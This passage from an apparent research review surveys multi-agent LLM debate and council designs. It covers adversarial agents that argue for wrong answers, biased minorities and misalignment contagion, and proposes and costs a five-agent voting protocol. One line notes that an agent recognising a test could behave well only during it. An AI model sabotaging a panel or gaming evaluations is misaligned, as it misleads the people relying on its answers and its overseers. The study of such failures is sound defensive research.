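
An operator who doesn't know whether a newcomer is honest can calculate how likely it must be to be adversarial before adding it does more harm than good. Based on final accuracy, the threshold is 29 / (29 + 20), or 59%. The measure that Nilayam and colleagues use gives 98%, which is misleadingly high because nearly all changes in the original panel already counted as harmful, so an adversary could hardly raise the share of harmful changes.

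**When the panel already has a bad member.** In a second set of tests, one agent from the panel's own family argued for wrong answers. The researchers then replaced one of the two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They looked at questions that all the honest agents first got right and counted how often at least one of them ended up wrong:

| Agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary and honest newcomer |
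|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The newcomer helped in all three settings, but the comparison overstates its effect. The last column counts the newcomer as one of the two honest agents, and a stronger model may rarely abandon a right answer. That can't explain the whole improvement for Llama. If at least one of two Llama agents went wrong on 30.8% of questions, each did so on at least 15.4% on average. Replacing one with an agent that never went wrong would still leave about 15%, well above 6.1%. The remaining difference could come from the newcomer protecting the other agent, or from easier questions, since the newcomer also had to answer them correctly at first.

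Nilayam and colleagues tested only one adversary at a time, on questions with checkable answers. More deceptive agents, or several working together, could do more damage.

Pappu and colleagues found much less harm in the survival exercises. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do worse, but the team's results hardly changed. They ran each condition only three times, but the result fits their finding about experts, because a team that settles on compromises dilutes any extreme ranking, good or bad. Agents can't compromise between two multiple-choice options or two solutions to an equation in the same way, which may be why the adversary did more damage in mathematics.

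### How far a stubborn agent can pull the others

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) model an agent that feels two pulls in every round. One is toward the peer whose answer it reads, and the other is toward a fixed belief of its own, which they call its anchor:

new belief = x + α(peer − x) + β(anchor − x)

Here x is the probability the agent currently gives to an answer, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls.

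If the peer never changes its mind, the equation suggests that the agent's belief settles where the two pulls cancel out, at (α × peer + β × anchor) / (α + β). For example, if the peer gives the right answer a probability of 0, the agent's anchor is 0.8, and the two pulls are equally strong, the agent settles at 0.4. Without an anchor, it would drift all the way to 0, however weak the peer's pull. In this model, extra rounds favour a stubborn agent, but the other agents' anchors limit how far it can move them.

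Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from 90 debates in which three copies of a model diagnosed an illness from a list of symptoms. The estimated pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three models. For Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, the anchors were close to the agents' first answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, they were usually well outside the range of first answers, so an agent's blind first answer may not show where it will pull the discussion.

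The evidence for hidden anchors is good only for Llama. In debates not used to fit the equation, the equation explained 44% of the variation in how Llama's beliefs changed, compared with about 5% for simpler statistical models. It did no better than the simpler models for Qwen, and far worse for gpt-oss. An anchor can also be wrong. Llama showed the strongest effect and was the least accurate, at 43% compared with 57% for the other two.

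### Biased minorities in larger groups

Studies of larger groups mostly use opinions or games instead of questions with right answers, so they show that agents influence each other but not how often this leads to mistakes.

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a minority of persistently biased agents shifted the opinions of agents that started out neutral. The neutral agents' justifications shifted even more than their opinions and came to resemble those of the biased agents. An operator who reads the justifications may therefore notice this influence earlier than one who tracks only the opinions.

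The outcome also depends on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) had agents repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. If enough agents in a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started with an opinion the group would normally reject, the group could settle on it. This didn't happen with Llama 3.1 8B and the same pair of opinions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that groups of different agents shift to a biased consensus less abruptly than groups of identical ones.

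A minority can also improve a group. In *Alignment Propagation*, adding one agent trained to cooperate raised cooperation in a group game from 26% to 62%. Trained agents had to make up about 20% of the group to shift the rest when every agent heard every message, and about 50% when agents negotiated in pairs. Limiting which agents see each other's messages thus seems to weaken a minority's influence, whether good or bad.

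Reminding agents of their instructions is not a reliable defence. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents became more antisocial over repeated three-player games, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

### What each safeguard does in the two situations

In this table, "tested" means that an experiment measured the effect, and "inference" means that it follows from arithmetic or related results:

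| Safeguard | One agent is much better | One agent is persistently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first round | Hurts if a plain vote follows (tested). Helps if the program weights the stored answers by past accuracy (inference). | Helps if a vote follows at once, because the agent has only one vote (inference). Does not protect later rounds (tested). |
| Anonymisation | No clear effect, but tested only with equally accurate agents. Could hurt if agents would have used a true record (inference). | Helps against false credentials (inference). Does not stop a wrong answer from spreading (tested). |
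| Rotating roles | Hurts slightly if the expert would otherwise always speak first (inference from tests of fixed orders). | Helps if the agent would otherwise always hold the role, and hurts if it would never have held it (inference). |
| Mixing developers | Hurts if weaker models can outvote the best one (tested). | Helps if the added member is honest and capable, and hurts if the added member is the bad one (both tested). |
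| Delphi-style iteration | Hurts if the summary only calls the expert an outlier (seen in one case). Helps if it passes on the expert's reasons (inference). | Helps with numbers, because a median limits extreme estimates (inference). Does nothing against a false but convincing reason (inference). |

An expert and a saboteur can look alike during a discussion, since either may be the only agent that disagrees with the rest. A rule that protects lone dissenters therefore protects both. The operator can better tell them apart by testing each agent separately on questions with known answers. The operator should repeat these tests, because an agent's reliability may change, and mix them in with ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

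## What would a protocol that combines the safeguards look like?

Several systems already combine some of the safeguards. The best known is llm-council, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in 2025. VentureBeat reported that he wrote it for fun over a weekend and said he wouldn't support it. Researchers have since tested the design, and Microsoft and the search company Perplexity now offer similar products.

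### Councils of models

Karpathy's description, which the linguistics blog post Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes, gives three stages:

1. The program sends the question to several models from different developers, and each answers without seeing the others' responses.
2. Each model reads all the answers under neutral labels such as "Response A", comments on them and ranks them. Its own answer is in the list, unmarked.
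3. One fixed model, the chairman, reads the answers and reviews and writes the final answer.

The members never revise their answers, so they can't pull one another into agreement. The chairman has most of the power, since it can follow the reviews or ignore them. The code calculates each answer's average rank but doesn't pass it to the chairman. It does pass on the name of the model behind every answer and review, so the anonymity ends after the second stage.

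Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, adapted this code for 100 invented cases of eye disease, and hid the names from the chair too. They built three councils of four models each. Another model compared every diagnosis and treatment plan with an expert's answer and judged whether following it could harm the patient:

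| Council | Right: council | Right: average member | Right: best member | Harmful: council | Harmful: average member | Harmful: best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 95% | 90.8% | 95% | 10% | 22.5% | 7% |
| Fast commercial models | 96% | 86.5% | 95% | 16% | 31.8% | 9% |
| Open models | 91% | 83.2% | 92% | 22% | 38.5% | 28% |

The councils clearly beat their average member, but on diagnosis they only matched their best member. In both commercial councils, a GPT-5.2 model gave fewer harmful answers alone than the council did. The study also didn't compare the councils with a simple vote over the first diagnoses, so we can't tell whether the reviews and the chair improved on that vote.

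A larger share of the councils' harmful answers were harmful only because they left something out (60% against 45%), so Misaghi and colleagues suspect that councils drop useful findings that only one member mentions. But councils gave so many fewer harmful answers that those harmful only through omission also fell, from about 14% of all answers to about 10%.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of such details directly. The models in its council don't review each other's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answer a research question, an analyst model organises the three anonymised answers into a written record, and a separate writer produces the final answer from that record alone. The final answer met 99.1% of the grading criteria that all three drafts had met, 85.7% of those that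 two had met, and 51.1% of those that only one had met. The program saves the analyst's record, so a reader can check whether the analyst or the writer dropped a point.

Overall, this council scored 70.98 and Claude alone scored 70.52, a difference that could be due to chance. Including its drafts, the council wrote almost three times as many tokens as Claude.

The commercial versions put more weight on showing disagreement. In Perplexity's Model Council, three models answer at once and a fourth combines their answers, showing where they agree and differ (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*). In Microsoft's version, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model write separate reports, and a judge model lists where they agree and diverge (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). The user can still read both reports in full, according to Microsoft's help page. The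 benchmark gains in Microsoft's announcement are for a different feature, in which one model revises another's draft.

### A protocol that records disagreement

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, proposes a more elaborate design called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). Four agents have fixed roles. The framer defines the problem, the explorer proposes options, the challenger looks for weaknesses, and the integrator combines ideas. A session has five phases:

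1. The group settles what the question is.
2. Each agent writes its first view before reading anyone else's.
3. The agents respond to one another. Every message has to be one of 14 types, such as a proposal, a challenge or a change of the agent's own position.
4. The group narrows its ideas to a few options.
5. The session ends with a decision, the objections that remain, a minority report and a list of conditions for reopening the question.

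The agents share a workspace with a section for "tensions", or unresolved disagreements. If no option wins within the allowed rounds, which happened in about half the sessions, a fixed series of rules picks one.

A weakness of DCI is that overconfident agents get extra influence when the agents score the options. The program multiplies each score by the confidence the agent reports, so an agent that reports 0.9 counts three times as much as one that reports 0.3.

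Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing all four roles and another model grading the results from 1 to 10:

| | DCI | One agent | Best of four separate answers, chosen by a judge | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 7.75 |
| Evidence split between perspectives (5) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.30 | 9.03 |
| Software design (10) | 8.13 | 8.73 | 9.19 | 5.78 |
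| Routine decisions (5) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.86 | 8.58 |
| Tokens per task | 237,565 | 3,809 | 31,987 | 9,458 |

DCI beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks, but about three fifths of that lead came from the ten software tasks, where debate did very badly. DCI beat a single agent only on the five tasks with split evidence, by 0.31 points, and used about 62 times as many tokens overall.

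98% of DCI sessions produced a minority report, and no sessions with the other methods did. But the protocol requires one, and Prakash counted the reports without checking whether the dissent in them was sound. The single agent listed more risks per task than DCI (10.5 against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8).

The three designs include these safeguards:

| Safeguard | llm-council | Wu and colleagues' council | DCI |
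|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymisation | For the reviewers, not the chairman | Yes, with fixed letters | No, messages carry role names |
| Rotating roles | No | No | No |
| Different developers | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a trial on five tasks |
| Delphi-style iteration | No | No | Partly, since agents revise but in open discussion |

### One protocol for five agents

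The following protocol is a proposal. Studies have tested several of its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole.

1. Choose five models whose errors overlap little, after dropping any that are far less accurate than the best.
2. Give each agent the question in its own conversation. Each one writes its answer, how it understood the question, and its evidence, including any that counts against its answer.
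3. Store all five answers before releasing any of them.
4. Count the votes. Accept a result of 5–0 or 4–1, but send a random sample of these to the next step anyway, and all of them if mistakes would be serious.
5. Check disputed answers against outside evidence, such as a test, a calculation or an independent document. If that settles the question, stop.
6. If the evidence is still divided, hold one revision round. In a new conversation, each agent reads all five answers, unnamed and in random order, and answers again in private. An agent that changes its answer has to name the evidence that changed it.
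7. Count the votes again. A changed answer counts only if the program can find the evidence the agent named. Otherwise the agent's first answer counts.
8. Report the result, both vote counts, the minority's best reason, and what new evidence would reopen the question.

All five agents answer at once and ordinary code counts the votes, so this protocol has no roles to rotate. If the task needs a written text, one agent has to write it, and the others can then vote on each part. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a secretary agent drafted a constitution from the agents' arguments, and the agents voted for or against every numbered point. Some panels also need a moderator, whose role can be limited. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the moderator decides who speaks next but sees only the discussion, not the problem or the proposed solution.

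### Following one question through

Suppose a museum asks in which year a city's first electric tram line began to carry passengers. The records are too long for one prompt, so each agent searches a different archive:

| Agent | Archive | First answer and evidence | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | City yearbooks | 1911, because the line appears among the works completed that year | 1911 |
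| B | Council minutes | 1911, because the council planned to open the line that autumn | 1913, naming the fare ledger |
| C | Tram company accounts | 1913, because the fare ledger is empty until March 1913 | 1913 |
| D | Photographs | 1911, because a photograph shows an opening ceremony | 1913, naming the newspaper report |
| E | Newspapers | 1913, because a report describes the first passengers | 1913 |

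The blind vote is 3–2 for 1911, so the program looks for outside evidence. A published history of the city gives 1911 in one chapter and 1913 in another. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, so the agents hold a revision round, and B and D change their answers.

The revised majority (4–1 for 1913) contradicts the blind one. The program finds both the ledger and the newspaper report in the archives, so the two changes count. The museum receives the answer 1913, both vote counts and the yearbook entry that supports A. It also learns that a passenger timetable from 1911 or 1912 would reopen the question.

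If B and D had written only that the other agents were convincing, the program would have counted their first answers, and 1911 would have won 3–2. The rule, which stops agents from switching merely because others disagree, would then also have blocked a correct change. If just one of the two had named evidence that the program could find, 1913 would still have won 3–2.

The rule doesn't show why an agent changed its answer. Batra and colleagues found that agents often settle on a new answer before they write the explanation, so B may have switched for another reason and then mentioned the ledger. The rule only ensures that a checkable reason exists. A person may still have to judge whether the ledger supports the answer, because an agent can cite a real document that isn't evidence for it.

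### What the protocol costs

When a question goes to a revision round, five agents write ten answers in total, two each. In that round, each agent sees its own earlier answer and the four written by the others, which makes 20 readings of other agents' answers. This number grows quickly with the size of the panel. Ten agents would need 10 × 9 = 90 readings.

The obvious alternative for the same number of answers is to ask one model ten times and take a vote, which needs no readings. Suppose the question takes 500 tokens and each answer takes 400:

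| | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, one revision round | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Ten separate answers from one model | 4,000 | 5,000 |

If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the panel costs 40% more. But the protocol holds a revision round only for some questions. If 20 out of 100 questions need one, the panel averages six answers and four readings per question, so it is fairer to compare it with six separate answers.

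Ten answers from one model also provide less independent opinion than five first answers from different models. With the error correlations that Chen measured (0.80 within one model and 0.42 between models), the ten repeated answers are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.80) = 1.2 independent voters, and the five first answers to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.42) = 1.9. Repeated answers from one model may still work better if that model is much more accurate than the others.

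### Why tests of whole protocols can't credit a part

In the eye-disease study, every council had members from different developers, separate first answers, anonymous reviews and a chair. The council of fast models was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than its average member, and any of these features could be the cause. The gain could also come from a much simpler process, because a chair that copied GPT-5.2 every time would have been right on 95% of the cases, one point less than the council.

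Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of one part by comparing their council with a single call that merged the same three drafts. The council scored 1.87 points higher, but it also used an extra call and wrote about three times as much text while merging the drafts. On the 68 tasks where the provider reported the same version of the merging model for both methods, the council scored 1.69 points lower.

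Prakash removed parts of DCI one at a time and tested each reduced version on 25 tasks. The scores were 8.61 without the roles, 8.32 without the message types and 8.33 without the procedure for reaching a decision. These are all slightly above the full protocol's 8.24, but that average covers all 45 tasks, including the routine ones on which DCI did badly. Without the routine tasks, the full protocol averages 8.60.

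Removing one part at a time can mislead even when the tasks match, because two safeguards may do the same job. In this invented example, the figures are the share of disagreements that an agent with a wrong first answer wins:

| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents answer in turn | 60% | 40% |
| Blind first round | 40% | 38% |

Removing both safeguards from the full protocol raises the figure by 22 points, from 38% to 60%. Removing only one raises it by two points, so each safeguard looks useless when the other is still in place.

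### A test that separates the effects

To see effects like these, researchers have to test the safeguards in combination:

| Safeguard | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first round | All five agents answer at once | Agents answer in turn and see earlier answers |
| Anonymisation | No names, new labels each round | Model names shown |
| Different developers | Five models from five developers | Five copies of a model that is as accurate as the mixed panel's average |
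| Rotation | A different agent writes the final answer each time | The same agent always writes it |
| Delphi-style feedback | Agents read a summary compiled by code and revise in private | Agents read and answer one another's full messages |

A protocol with five safeguards, each on or off, has 2⁵ = 32 versions. Testing a well-chosen half of them is enough to measure the effect of each safeguard and each pair, provided that combinations of three or more have no additional effect.

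Such designs are practical on a smaller scale. *EO-Agents* (2026) assigned one of two models to each of three roles in all eight possible ways. Dietrich's test of hidden model names also had eight versions.

Every version should use 11 model calls per question: five first answers, five revisions and one final answer. Two controls should use the same number: a no-peer control, in which an agent still writes the final answer, and a vote over 11 separate answers from the best single model. The researchers should also report token counts, because reading other agents' messages uses more tokens without adding calls.

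Versions of the protocol that differ only after the first round should start from the same stored answers. *PACE* (2026) uses the same five samples both for a vote and as the first round of a debate, so the two differ only in the debate's messages.

Extra conditions can separate different kinds of peer influence. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a model answers a yes-or-no question, then answers again after it either reflects with no opponent, is told that another assistant disagrees, or is told that an assistant specialised in the field disagrees. The opponent never gives a reason, so comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of being contradicted, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the expert label.

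For each version, researchers need to measure accuracy and influence, including how often wrong first answers prevail over right ones and the reverse. When agents answer in turn, measuring influence requires asking each agent the question separately, in a conversation the panel never sees. Every version should include these extra calls because they are part of the measurement.

The test also needs many questions. If exactly one of two versions is right on 10% of questions, a test with 1,000 questions can measure the difference in their accuracy to within about two percentage points. For some questions, each agent should get only part of the evidence, because a safeguard may matter only when agents have different information.
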